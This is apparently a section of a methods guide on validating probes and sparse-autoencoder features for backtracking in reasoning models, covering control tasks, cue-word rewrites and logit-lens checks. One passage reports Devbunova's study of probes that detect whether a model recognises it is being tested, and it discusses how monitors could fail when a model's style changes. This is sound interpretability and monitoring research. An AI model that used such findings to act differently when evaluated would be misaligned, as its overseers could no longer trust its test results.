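*Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole label sequences between inputs, so each label keeps its position but is paired with the wrong text. Control probes trained on these labels did only as well as position alone would allow. Swapping label sequences between reasoning traces would measure how much a backtracking probe could gain from position, though the researcher would first have to align traces of different lengths.

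### Choosing what the random labels depend on

In the survey *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) notes that Hewitt and Liang's control task suits properties of words, but that its use for properties of sentences is less clear. Backtracking is a property of a reasoning step, so the researcher has to decide which word, if any, should determine the control label.

The current token is a poor basis for control labels at sentence ends. It is nearly always a full stop, another closing mark or a line break, so the control probe has to learn labels for only a few tokens. The token's identity is also easy to read from the residual stream, so the control score will be close to perfect, and selectivity will be near zero or negative even for a good backtracking probe.

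Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, found negative selectivity for two of the 12 properties they probed in the Pythia models: a word's distance from the word it depends on grammatically, and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Both properties depend heavily on context, while the control labels depended only on the word, which was easier to decode. Selectivity was negative at all 19 points in training they examined, but it rose steadily, so the probes were still getting better at the real task. A negative value means that the control was easier, and the activations may still contain the information.

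#### The preceding content word

A more useful control assigns a random label to each content word and gives every sentence the label of its last content word. Numbers can be left out because most are rare, so "so the total is 14" would get the label for "total". A probe that reads the activation at the full stop can learn these labels only if that activation contains information about the earlier word.

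If the real score is much higher than this control score, memorised vocabulary is unlikely to explain it. However, the probe could still be detecting the upcoming word, or relying on words with a real connection to backtracking, such as "fit" in "doesn't fit perfectly". A probe can learn that one useful link without being able to memorise hundreds of arbitrary ones.

The words in a control task must occur in both the training and test data. For some of their properties, Wang and colleagues split the data so that no word or word sequence appeared in both sets, so the control probes couldn't predict the test labels. The researchers scored these probes with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than the mean. Because the control $R^2$ was negative, selectivity was higher than the real probe's score, and for some properties it exceeded 1.

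Splitting traces by problem, which is necessary for other reasons, can cause a milder version of this. "Triangle" may occur only in training problems and "train" only in test problems. If 70% of the test sentences have a content word that also occurs in training, a control probe with evenly split labels can reach at most about 85% accuracy (70%, plus half of the remaining 30%). The simplest fix is to score the control only on words that occur in both training and test problems.

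#### The next word

Control labels that depend on the next word address the coming-word account more directly. Another experiment shows why such labels are needed. Wang and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. Each sentence had one to four nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The probe read the last token before the verb, and the control labels depended on that token.

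Always choosing the more common answer gave 66.9% accuracy, and a rule based only on the last token gave 84.7%. The probe reached 93%, so it used more than the last token. But the label describes the form of the next word, so neither the control nor the rule could show whether the probe detected information about the subject or a prediction of the verb. A backtracking probe at a full stop is ambiguous in the same way if "Wait" usually comes next.

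A control task could give each possible next word a random label, so that "Wait" and "Now" might count as positive, and "So" and "But" as negative. A high score on this task would show that the probe can use the next word. A low score would be less informative, because detecting "Wait" alone is easier than sorting the whole vocabulary into two arbitrary groups.

Selectivity can be misleading, as the invented data shows. "Wait" comes next in 240 of the 1,000 cases. Suppose the random labels split the other 760 cases evenly. A detector that recognises only "Wait" then has an AUC of about 0.69 on the control task and 0.91 on the real one. Its selectivity is 0.22 even though it uses nothing but the next word.

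#### Real labels shuffled within each next word

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* suggests a better design, although it addresses a different confound. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied activations from step-by-step solutions into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each activation by whether copying it produced the right answer, then trained probes to predict these labels on 25 tasks. Earlier activations produced the right answer more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position.

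They built two controls for position. One gave all activations at the same position a single random label. The other shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but randomized which activations were labeled successful. They had split the data into five parts and did this shuffle separately for each.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
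| AUC with real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUC with one random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| AUC with real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The random labels depend entirely on position, so they measure how well a probe can read it. The shuffled labels are the relevant check for a confound because they measure how much position could contribute to the real score. That possible contribution was small, and the real probes did better than the shuffled-label control on all 25 tasks in both models. Neither control holds the current token fixed, so a probe that detected when the model had just written the answer could still pass both.

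For backtracking, the researcher can shuffle the real labels among cases with the same next word. In the invented data, 180 of the 240 "Wait" cases and 20 of the 760 others would still be labeled as backtracking, but they would be chosen at random within each group. A detector for "Wait" has an expected AUC of 0.91 on these labels, the same as on the real ones, so its selectivity is zero. A perfect backtracking detector has a selectivity of only about 0.09, because the next word alone already gives an AUC of 0.91. The mixed probe that also detects half of the silent backtracks has a selectivity of less than 0.03. Differences this small need narrow confidence intervals, and it is useful to report the AUC within each next-word group as well.

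This control is close to matching cases on the next token, but the control probe gets the same activations, layer and number of training examples as the real probe, so both have the same chance to overfit. The control also doesn't need a list of cue words.

Shuffling labels among cases with the same next word can cause two problems. First, if a next word occurs only once, its case keeps its real label, which makes the control too strong. Rare next words should therefore share a group. Second, cases with the same next word can still differ in $p_{\text{cue}}$, so a probe that detects this probability can beat the control without detecting backtracking. Shuffling only among cases that also have similar $p_{\text{cue}}$ removes most of this advantage but, like matching, can hide a real signal.

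#### Cue words in text without reasoning

Researchers can also train a control probe on text with no problem-solving in it, such as recipes, travel writing or scripted dialogue. The probe learns to predict, at sentence ends, whether a word like "Wait" or "But" comes next. The researcher then applies it to the reasoning traces without retraining, and its AUC for backtracking shows how well a general cue-word predictor detects backtracking. This is not a control task in Hewitt and Liang's sense, because the labels aren't random.

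If the backtracking probe does no better than the control probe, there is little reason to think it detects more than the coming word. A large advantage is harder to interpret, because the model may use different activations to predict "Wait" in a proof and in a conversation. The control probe could then fail on the traces for reasons unrelated to strategy. Measuring its AUC for predicting the cue word in those traces would check for this. If that AUC is also low, the backtracking probe's advantage is weak evidence that it detects backtracking.

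The training text needs some filtering because people in dialogue also say "Wait" when they change their minds. Instructions such as "Wait ten minutes" are safer examples, but they use the word so differently that the probe may transfer poorly.

The table applies each control to the detector that uses only whether "Wait" comes next, with an AUC of 0.91 on the real task.

| Control | Selectivity of the "Wait" detector | What a large advantage over the control makes unlikely |
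|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled over all cases | 0.41 | The score comes from choosing the best result on the test data |
| Random label per preceding content word | About 0.41 if those words are unrelated to "Wait" | The score comes from memorised vocabulary |
| Random label per next word | About 0.22 | The score comes from memorising an arbitrary label for each next word |
| Real labels shuffled within each next word | 0 | The next word alone explains the score |
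| Cue-word probe from other text | 0 if it transfers perfectly | General cue-word prediction explains the score |

### Does the control measure the probe or the activations?

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe itself can learn random labels, so control accuracy should depend only on the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by giving probes the same control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Control accuracy should have been the same on both, but it fell on the random copy, from 48.8% to 35.8% for logistic regression and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a small neural network.

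They also tried a method with no separate classifier, which trains a series of artificial input vectors to make GPT-2 itself output the tag. By selectivity, this method looked the worst of the three, at 19.8 points compared with 40.8 for logistic regression. Its control accuracy was 74.5% with GPT-2's trained weights but fell to 7.7% with random weights. With random weights it also got only 13.1% on the real tags, barely more than the 12.6% from always guessing the most common one. The method could learn very little without GPT-2's training, so its high control accuracy was a poor measure of its own capacity to memorise.

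This dependence on the activations is useful for a cue-word control, because the researcher wants to know how easily the probe can read the next word from a given activation. But it makes selectivity a bad way to compare layers. The next word generally becomes easier to read towards the last layer, so the control score rises and selectivity can fall, even if the strategy is equally readable at every layer. Plotting the real and control scores separately shows which of them changed.

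### Measuring information instead of accuracy

Belinkov's survey describes two alternatives from information theory. Pimentel and colleagues replace the control task with a control function $c$, which transforms the activation $\mathbf{h}$, for instance by removing some of its contents. They then measure how much information about the label $z$ is lost:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(z; \mathbf{h}) - I(z; c(\mathbf{h}))$$

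At the last layer, $c$ could discard everything except $p_{\text{cue}}$. The gain $\mathcal{G}$ would then be the quantity that the log-loss comparison with the next-token baseline estimates. If $c$ removed everything instead, the gain would include all the information that the cue word provides. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz later found control functions and control tasks to be almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments.

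Voita and Titov measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number, the minimum description length, reflects both how accurate the probe becomes and how hard the labels are to learn. One way to estimate it is to send the labels in batches. A probe trained on the earlier batches predicts the next one, and its log loss on that batch is the batch's code length. A probe that learns quickly therefore gives a shorter total code than one that reaches the same accuracy slowly.

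Description length can favor a lexical shortcut over real detection of backtracking, because a cue word like "Wait" is very quick to learn. Suppose that a probe learns the "Wait" rule after 50 of the 1,000 invented cases. Those 50 take 0.72 bits each to encode and the remaining 950 take 0.33 each, for a total of about 350 bits. Another probe learns to detect backtracking perfectly, but only after 500 cases, which take about 360 bits. The cue detector therefore has a slightly shorter description length. The measure is still good for showing that a probe needed a lot of data to learn its task.

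### Running and reporting the controls

The researcher should first choose the probe's type, layer and regularisation on the real task, using only training problems. To check the pipeline, they should then shuffle all the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. Next, they should train a second probe with a random label for each preceding content word. Its settings should match the real probe's, because it measures how much that exact probe can memorise.

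The next control to run shuffles the real labels among examples that share both a next word and a band of $p_{\text{cue}}$. The control probe should be tuned separately. Mehrafarin and Konstas reused the regularisation they had chosen for the real probe, which is simple but could leave the control probe unnecessarily weak and so make selectivity look too high. A cue-word probe trained outside reasoning traces is also worth adding if suitable text is available.

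One draw of random labels is not enough, especially when a few common words cover most of the cases. *Refit the Probe* uses ten shuffles for each of three trained copies of a model, and a backtracking study could use more, because linear probes take little compute to train.

A report should give the real and control AUCs separately, because a selectivity of 0.2 could mean 0.9 against 0.7 or 0.7 against 0.5. It should also give the number of draws and their spread, the share of test cases whose content word occurs in training, the rule for grouping rare next words, and an interval computed by resampling whole problems. It should name the control used for each selectivity figure, since the same "Wait" detector can score 0.41 or zero depending on the control.

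## Adding and removing cue words in test text

Baselines and control tasks depend on finding cases where the cue word or the behaviour occurs without the other, and ordinary traces contain few of them. Researchers can create as many as they need by rewriting the text. A backtracking detector should still flag a backtracking passage after its cue words are removed, and should not flag a passage that has cue words but no backtracking.

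| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Adding the rows gives 14. Wait, that leaves out the last row, so the total is 17. |
| Cue-free | Adding the rows gives 14. That leaves out the last row, which holds another 3. The total is 17. |
| Cue-only | Adding the rows gives 14 minutes. Wait that long before taking the second reading. |

The test needs both cue-free passages, which contain backtracking or verification without cue words, and cue-only passages, which contain cue words without either behavior. A detector that always fires scores perfectly on cue-free passages, and one that never fires scores perfectly on cue-only passages. Let $R$ be the share of cue-free passages on which the detector fires, and $F$ the share of cue-only passages on which it fires. Then $R - F$ is 0 for both of these detectors, 1 for a perfect one, and close to −1 for a detector of the word "Wait".

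The original and cue-free versions in the table are identical up to the full stop after "14", so this pair tests only probes that read activations within or after the revision.

### Injecting words into web text

Ma and colleagues applied both halves of the test to SAE features in six models. They first looked for features that respond more to reasoning than to other text. The reasoning came from s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 hard maths problems with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, and from General Inquiry, a set of about 6,000 questions on many subjects with written-out reasoning. The other text came from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and papers.

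They took 1,000 passages from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and scored each feature on each passage by its highest activation on any token. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Ma and colleagues chose the top 100 features for each combination of model, layer and dataset as candidates. These features had an average $d$ between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main experiments, so they were fairly weak detectors of reasoning. Ranking Gemma-3-4B's features by AUC instead gave a top 100 with a mean AUC of only 0.67.

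For each candidate, the researchers listed the tokens and short token sequences on which it was most active in the reasoning text, then inserted some of them into 500 passages from the Pile. They tried eight methods. Four used three single tokens, placed at the front of the passage, at intervals through it, in place of random words, or in a comma-separated list. The other four used sequences of two or three tokens, sometimes to keep a word with the words that usually precede it. Three tokens make up about 5% of a 64-token passage.

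They then calculated $d$ again, this time between passages with and without the inserted words, and classified each feature by the largest effect from any of the eight methods. The last column of the table converts $d$ to the AUC for telling the two sets of passages apart. The conversion assumes normally distributed activations, but real activations are skewed, so the AUC is only a rough guide.

| Class | Effect of the inserted words | Approximate AUC |
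|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d$ of at least 0.8, p < 0.01 | 0.71 or more |
| Partially token-driven | $d$ from 0.5 to 0.8, p < 0.01 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Weakly token-driven | $d$ from 0.2 to 0.5, p < 0.05 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Context-dependent | $d$ below 0.2, or not significant | Below 0.56 |

Ma and colleagues report that 45–90% of candidates responded to the inserted words, counting the top three classes together. In the next table, "strong" means token-driven and "any" means any of the three classes.

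| Model and layer | Maths: strong | Maths: any | General: strong | General: any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 17 | 54% | 79% | 47% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23% | 45% | 33% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 27 | 38% | 75% | 29% | 64% |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 17 | 58% | 90% | 46% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | 63% | 90% | 47% | 78% |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | 66% | 89% | 39% | 72% |
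| R1 distillation of Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46% | 77% | 25% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 37% | 83% | 26% | 67% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 8% | 46% | 6% | 43% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 2% | 56% | 1% | 43% |

The first seven rows are the main experiments, where the strong share ranges from 23% to 66%. The last three come from an appendix, and in the two Gemma-2 models hardly any features responded strongly. In the abstract, Ma and colleagues give the 45–90% range for all 22 configurations, but that range holds only for the main 14. Across all 22 it is 43–96%, and the highest values come from two reruns that ranked the features differently.

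The share of features with a strong effect is more informative than the total, because a small effect is weak evidence that a feature is a word detector. With a $d$ of 0.2, a feature's activations differ only slightly between passages that contain its top words and passages that don't.

Taking the largest of eight effects probably produced very few false positives. With 500 passages in each group, $d$ has a standard error of about 0.06, so a value of 0.2 is more than three standard errors from zero. Even with eight attempts per feature, fewer than one feature in 100 should reach 0.2 by chance.

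Under this rule, a feature is labelled "token-driven" even if it responds strongly to one kind of insertion and not at all to the other seven. In Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, putting the cue words at the front of the passage had the largest effect for 70% of the maths candidates. The comparison passages had nothing inserted, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the text. Inserting three unrelated words as a placebo would have shown how much.

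Inserting the words also raised the activations of those same candidates on Pile passages. The median rose from 26 to 69, about a third of the way to the 144 measured on reasoning text. The mean rose from 417 to 550, close to the reasoning-text mean of 558, but a small number of very active features dominate the means.

### Paraphrasing the reasoning

In a second stage, Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 of the context-dependent features from each configuration. They gave Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and some reasoning passages that strongly activated it. Gemini proposed a pattern that the feature might detect and wrote two kinds of counterexample. One was text that contains the pattern but no reasoning. The other was a paraphrase of an activating passage that was supposed to keep its content and reasoning but change the vocabulary, syntax or style.

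Let $M$ be the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning samples. Text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it raised the feature's activation above $M/2$. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below $M/20$. Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round, stopping after ten rounds or once it had three valid examples of each.

None of the 248 features in the main experiments came out as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classed 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. Another 126 features, from the appendix models and the alternative rankings, gave the same result. (A table on how quickly the search finished covers 153 features rather than 248, and Ma and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

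Some of the counterexamples are convincing. One feature in Gemma-3-4B seems to respond to the phrase "First, I need to". It fired on a passage about wiping crumbs off a table, but not on a paraphrase, without that phrase, about dividing nine cookies among three friends.

Other examples are less convincing. One supposedly non-reasoning passage describes someone checking car tyres who needs to "figure out which tire looks low", which is simple practical reasoning. For another feature, one original passage contains a plan for answering a question about AI ethics, beginning with the data used for training. Its apparent paraphrase only asserts that the ethical risks are greatest during data collection. The content is similar, but the plan is missing, so a feature that detected planning *should* not activate on the paraphrase.

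A feature can also fail this stage by making only a few errors. Gemini could make up to 50 attempts of each kind and needed only three successes, so a feature that handled 47 of 50 paraphrases correctly could still fail. In practice, errors were more common than that. For three quarters of the features, the search ended within two rounds, so at least three in ten attempts of each kind succeeded. Reporting Gemini's success rate for each feature would show this more clearly than a verdict of genuine or not.

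Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the top features in Gemma-3-12B, each to twice its maximum activation, while the model answered questions. Accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 went from 26.7% to 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% for the three features. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it went from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Ma and colleagues call these changes minimal in their abstract, which seems wrong. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the intervention may simply have damaged the model's output.

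Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, had more success steering with features chosen for their activity on reasoning vocabulary. Amplifying these features raised benchmark performance by 2.2% and made traces 20.5% longer. Ma and colleagues used the SAE from that project for their injection tests on the R1 distillation but steered only Gemma, so the two results don't contradict each other. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats steering a strategy and identifying its computation as "separate achievements". A cue-word feature could well be enough for steering.

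### Why a sparse dictionary keeps the cue

The theorem of Ma and colleagues offers a reason why so many candidates would respond to words. It uses the simplified activation $\mathbf{h} = a\mathbf{v}_1 + b\mathbf{g}$, with a constant cue $\mathbf{v}_1$ and a varied part $\mathbf{g}$ spread evenly over $n$ other dimensions. The SAE has one unit for each of these directions, so it could rebuild $\mathbf{h}$ perfectly. But its unit activations $\mathbf{z}$ have to minimise

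$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{W}\mathbf{z} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$$

Here $\mathbf{W}$ holds the directions of the units, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on the total activation. Because the directions are perpendicular, each unit's activation can be solved for separately. It is the component of $\mathbf{h}$ along the unit's direction, shrunk by $\lambda/2$, or zero if that component is smaller than $\lambda/2$.

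The cue puts all its strength into one unit and loses only $\lambda/2$. The varied part has the same total strength however many dimensions it covers, so with more dimensions each unit gets less, and more of the units fall below the threshold. If we measure strength by squared length, the share of the varied part that survives is, on average, at most

$$\frac{2\,\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

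where $\phi$ is the standard normal density.

If the penalty ratio $\lambda/b$ is 0.4, the threshold is $0.2b$. With 100 dimensions, each component of the varied part has a standard deviation of $0.1b$, so it stays nonzero only if it is more than two standard deviations from zero. The bound is then $2\phi(2)/2 = 0.054$, or 5.4%. With 400 dimensions, the standard deviation is $0.05b$ and the threshold is four standard deviations from zero, so the bound falls to $2\phi(4)/4$, which is less than 0.01%. In both cases, a cue with $a = b$ keeps 80% of its length, or 64% of its squared length.

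The bound is on the generous side. An exact formula in the proof gives about 1.2% at 100 dimensions.

This result depends heavily on the varied part being spread evenly. If backtracking always involved one particular direction, such as one for "the last step was wrong", that direction would behave like the cue in this model and the SAE would keep it.

The effect is also weaker for SAEs that have no such penalty and just keep the $K$ most active units. For these, Ma and colleagues prove that the surviving share is at most

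$$\frac{K}{n}\left(2\ln(2n) + 2\right)$$

With $K = 5$ and 400 dimensions, that allows up to 19%. Neither bound applies to a linear probe, because it has no sparsity constraint on activations.

### How much carries over to backtracking probes

Ma and colleagues chose their candidate features by comparing reasoning with web text, not by looking for backtracking, and a 64-token passage has little room for a backtrack. They publish interpretations of 20 features from one configuration. Most concern planning phrases or formal vocabulary, and none is about changing course. The selection also seems to depend on each dataset's writing style, because in the Gemma-3 models only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for maths were also in the top 100 for general questions.

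The definition of a genuine feature is deliberately strict. It excludes a feature that responds both to "Wait" and to real backtracking. It would also exclude the mixed probe from the invented data, even though that probe catches half of the silent backtracks. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out mixed features, or information that many features carry jointly. A probe on the full activation could use such information, but they didn't test any probes of that kind.

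*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports a similar test on linear probes for whether a prompt is a test of the model or an ordinary request. Other researchers had already trained probes to detect this. Test prompts usually come from benchmarks with a rigid format, such as multiple choice, while ordinary requests are free-form, so format is a confound, just as "Wait" is for backtracking.

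To separate context from format, Devbunova built all four combinations of the two. A language model rewrote ordinary requests as benchmark questions, and opening turns from the MuTual dialogue dataset served as free-form tests. A probe trained in the usual way, on benchmark questions against free-form requests, classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of the free-form tests. Its $R - F$ was about −0.95, close to that of a pure format detector.

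A probe trained on all four combinations classified 100% of the free-form tests and 7.2% of the rewritten requests as tests, for an $R - F$ of 0.93. The model and the kind of probe were unchanged, so the training data determined what the probe detected.

The second result may be inflated. The free-form tests all came from MuTual, and the probe's test items came from the same sources as its training items, so the probe could have learned to recognise MuTual dialogues. For backtracking, training on all four combinations of cue and behaviour seems well worth trying, as long as the final test uses new problems and a different rewriter.

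### Features computed over whole passages

In *Beyond Token Scale* (September 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues responded to the problem by changing what an SAE encodes. An ordinary SAE has to reconstruct each token's activation, which encourages it to represent wording. They instead trained SAEs on the mean activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. The Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs that mean, the Cross-Chunk SAE predicts the mean of a neighbouring chunk, and the Joint-Chunk SAE does both. They compared these with two token-level SAEs, BatchTopK and Temporal. Temporal also pushes neighbouring tokens towards similar codes. All five used the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the same billion tokens of the Pile and the same number of features.

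For the reasoning test, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 500 passages for each of five relations, with a target length of about 280–420 words. One relation was backtracking, which means revising an earlier choice after an obstacle or new information. For each relation, Wang and colleagues used 400 passages to pick one feature in each SAE and kept 100 for testing. They set each feature's threshold so that the feature fired on at most 5% of 208 Pile documents, and fixed both the feature and the threshold before making any rewrites.

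DeepSeek then wrote two new passages for each of the 100 passages. The cue-free version kept the relation, broad topic and approximate length, but had new characters and sentence structures and none of the listed cue words, their variants or direct equivalents. The cue-only version kept the topic and setting, dropped the events that made up the relation, and had to include the words that had activated the two token-level features. A validation step and a blind review removed failed rewrites before scoring, leaving 100 passages of each kind per relation.

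Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature fired on 66% of the cue-free passages, while the token-level features fired on under 5%. With 100 passages, the 95% interval around 66% runs from about 56% to 75%, so sampling error can't explain the gap.

The exact cue-only results are harder to determine because Wang and colleagues show them for each relation only in a chart. They describe Mean-Chunk as rejecting cue-only passages. In the text, they report a combined score that averages $R$ and $1 - F$ over the five relations. Doubling this score and subtracting 1 gives the average $R - F$.

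| SAE | Combined score | Average $R - F$ |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 46.6% | −7 points |
| Temporal | 25.9% | −48 points |
| Joint-Chunk, three settings | 59.2–64.0% | +18 to +28 points |

Both token-level SAEs had combined scores below 50%, which is what a feature that never fires would get. Temporal's features fired far more often on text with the cue words but no reasoning than on text with the reasoning but no cue words. The Joint-Chunk features fired more often on the latter, but the difference was far below the 100 points a perfect detector would get.

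The comparison also favours the chunk-level SAEs, because the cue-only passages contain words chosen to activate the token-level features and the cue-free passages leave such words out. In the study by Ma and colleagues, Gemini searched for words or phrases that activate each feature, but nobody ran such a search for Mean-Chunk's feature. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the test "baseline-anchored". Running Gemini's search on Mean-Chunk would be the obvious next step.

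A bigger limitation for someone building a probe is that these passages *describe* backtracking. A base model reads a story about somebody changing a plan, and the feature detects that topic. A reasoning model that abandons its own approach is doing something different, and the same feature may or may not respond. The feature also couldn't warn that a backtrack is coming, because the chunk mean includes everything after the revision. The 66% does show that the meaning of a revision can be read from averaged activations without the usual words, so the failure of token-level features looks less like a limit of the model.

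### Writing the test passages

A researcher testing a backtracking probe this way should start with steps from held-out test problems, using labels that people have confirmed. Both backtracks and ordinary steps need to be rewritten with the same instructions. If only the backtracks are rewritten, the probe can separate the classes by the rewriter's style.

It helps to rewrite each step twice, once changing only the cue word and once turning the whole passage into plain prose. A probe that still works after the first edit but not the second may depend on hesitant phrasing such as "that can't be right". The list of banned words in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* is a good start. It includes "wait" and "hmm" as well as phrases like "scratch that", "on second thought" and "going back". The researcher should add "but" and "however", which are missing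 from the list.

#### Lost meaning

Rewriters tend to remove the correction along with the cue word. If a language model is asked to remove "Wait" from the example about the rows, it might produce "Adding all the rows, including the last, gives 17." The answer is right, but the text no longer revises anything, so a good probe should not activate, and the test would count that as a miss.

When the revision changes a number, a simple check is whether the abandoned value still appears before the new one. When it changes the approach, human readers who don't know which version they are reading should judge whether the passage abandons an earlier step. The report should include the fraction of rewrites they reject, because a high fraction suggests that they also accepted some bad ones.

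Cue-only text has the opposite problem, because an inserted cue may cause the behaviour. Kou and colleagues found that inserting "Wait," led to revisions about four times as often as inserting "Next,". *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that starting the answer of the base model Olmo-3-7B with "Okay" is enough to elicit reasoning, and that inserting cues early in the answer improved the model's accuracy on MATH-500. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in part of the training data, "chicken" became a reasoning cue.

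A probe that fires after an inserted "Wait" may therefore correctly predict what the model will do. To check, the researcher can have the model continue each cue-only passage several times and separately analyse the passages where it revises. The model is less likely to revise if the passage uses "wait" in its ordinary sense, as in the example about the second reading. Inserting a neutral word such as "Next," in the same place shows how much the probe reacts to any insertion.

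#### New cues

A rewriter told not to use "Wait" might open half of its revisions with "On review", which only replaces one cue with another. Counting the most common openings in the rewritten backtracks and the rewritten ordinary steps will catch the obvious cases, and a surface baseline trained on the rewrites can catch others. The baseline will always have some success, since words like "leaves out" are part of what makes the text a revision, but no single phrase should account for much of that success.

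Cues added to test text can hide a probe's failure as well as cause one. In Devbunova's study, the rewriter sometimes added answers when it turned requests into multiple-choice questions. The standard probe classed 55–70% of the rewritten requests as tests, but 94–95% after Devbunova removed the answers. The added answers had made the probe look less dependent on format than it was.

#### Text unlike the model's own

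A probe trained on one model's traces may do badly on cue-free text simply because another model wrote it. The best control is a paraphrase by the same rewriter that keeps the cue words. If the probe's score falls just as far on this paraphrase, the unfamiliar style caused the drop. If the score falls only when the cue words are removed, the probe was using them.

The researcher can also compute the average log-probability per token that the model gives each passage and compare rewrites with the model's own traces. Very improbable rewrites are best left out. Text that the model generates with the cue words banned has less of this problem, though the ban can also force unusual wording.

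For a probe that reads before the revision, the heavy rewrite also has to cover the sentences leading up to the revision. The researcher should then check that $p_{\text{cue}}$ is low at the reading point.

#### Thresholds carried over

Rewriting can shift all of a probe's scores without making the probe worse at separating backtracks from ordinary steps. Suppose the scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 on ordinary steps and 2.5 on backtracks, and a standard deviation of 1 on both. A threshold of 1.64 flags 5% of ordinary steps and 80% of backtracks. If rewriting lowers every score by 1, the same threshold flags only 44% of backtracks, but the AUC is still 0.96.

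Rescoring a feature can change its results even when the feature itself stays the same. Wang and colleagues rescored the token-level SAEs by averaging their codes over 128-token chunks and setting new thresholds on the same 208 Pile documents. The share of original passages on which BatchTopK's backtracking feature fired then fell by 31 percentage points, and the share of cue-only texts it rejected rose by 24 points. The limits of $M/2$ and $M/20$ that Ma and colleagues used don't suit an ordinary linear probe, because its score, unlike an SAE feature, isn't exactly zero most of the time.

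Results for cue-free text should therefore include three numbers: the AUC against rewritten ordinary steps, the recall at the original threshold, and the recall at a threshold that gives the same false-alarm rate on rewritten ordinary steps. The recall at the original threshold indicates how well a deployed monitor would work if the model's style changed, while the other two are better evidence of what the probe detects. The false-alarm rate on cue-only text should be reported in the same way. With 100 passages per version, each rate is uncertain by up to 10 percentage points either way, and reducing that to 5 points takes about 400 passages per version.

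## Comparing a direction with one that only predicts the cue word

A contrastive direction for backtracking may mostly be a direction for "Wait". Comparing it with a direction that only predicts the cue word tests this without rewriting any text. The quickest version uses the logit lens to see which tokens the backtracking direction promotes. A stronger version fits a second direction to the probability of cue words and runs the same tests on both. These include a task where cue words play no part, which the cue-word direction should fail.

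### A direction that doesn't promote "Wait"

Ward, Lin and colleagues used the logit lens in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, published in July 2025. They ran the same reasoning traces through Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek's reasoning-distilled version of it. They computed a backtracking direction from each model at layer 10 of 32, using activations from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. This layer and window worked best for steering.

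The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Each direction made the reasoning model, but not the base model, write "wait" and "hmm" more often. Ward and colleagues concluded that the base model already represents some concept that reasoning training later connects to backtracking.

We can't tell from the cosine what that concept is. Both models are given the same traces and have to predict the next words, so the two versions of the direction would also be similar if it captured a coming "Wait" or a hesitant style.

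To test whether the direction simply promotes cue words, the researchers averaged its effect on the scores of a set $C$ of cue tokens:

$$s(\mathbf{v}) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{w \in C}\mathbf{w}_w \cdot \mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_w$ is the row of the output matrix for token $w$. Base-model directions from early and middle layers did not significantly promote cue words by this score. Directions from later layers did promote them, but steered less well. The researchers took this as evidence that the layer-10 direction captures "a more abstract concept".

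The score has two problems. Read literally, the definition of $C$ includes every token that contains "wait" or "but", such as "button" and "distribution". If only 20 of 200 matching tokens were real cue words, boosting each of those 20 by 1 would raise the average by only 0.1. $C$ also omits "hmm", although it is counted in the steering results.

Probabilities also depend only on differences between scores, so a direction that lowers every other token's score and leaves the score for "Wait" unchanged makes "Wait" more likely even though $s(\mathbf{v})$ is zero. It is better to subtract the average over the whole vocabulary from $s(\mathbf{v})$, list the top tokens, and report the same figure for random directions of equal length.

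### What the logit lens misses

Even a perfect score would cover only part of a direction's effect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that the logit lens measures a vector's direct effect on the output but not its effects through later layers. Llama-8B has 22 more layers after layer 10, which could turn a direction into "Wait".

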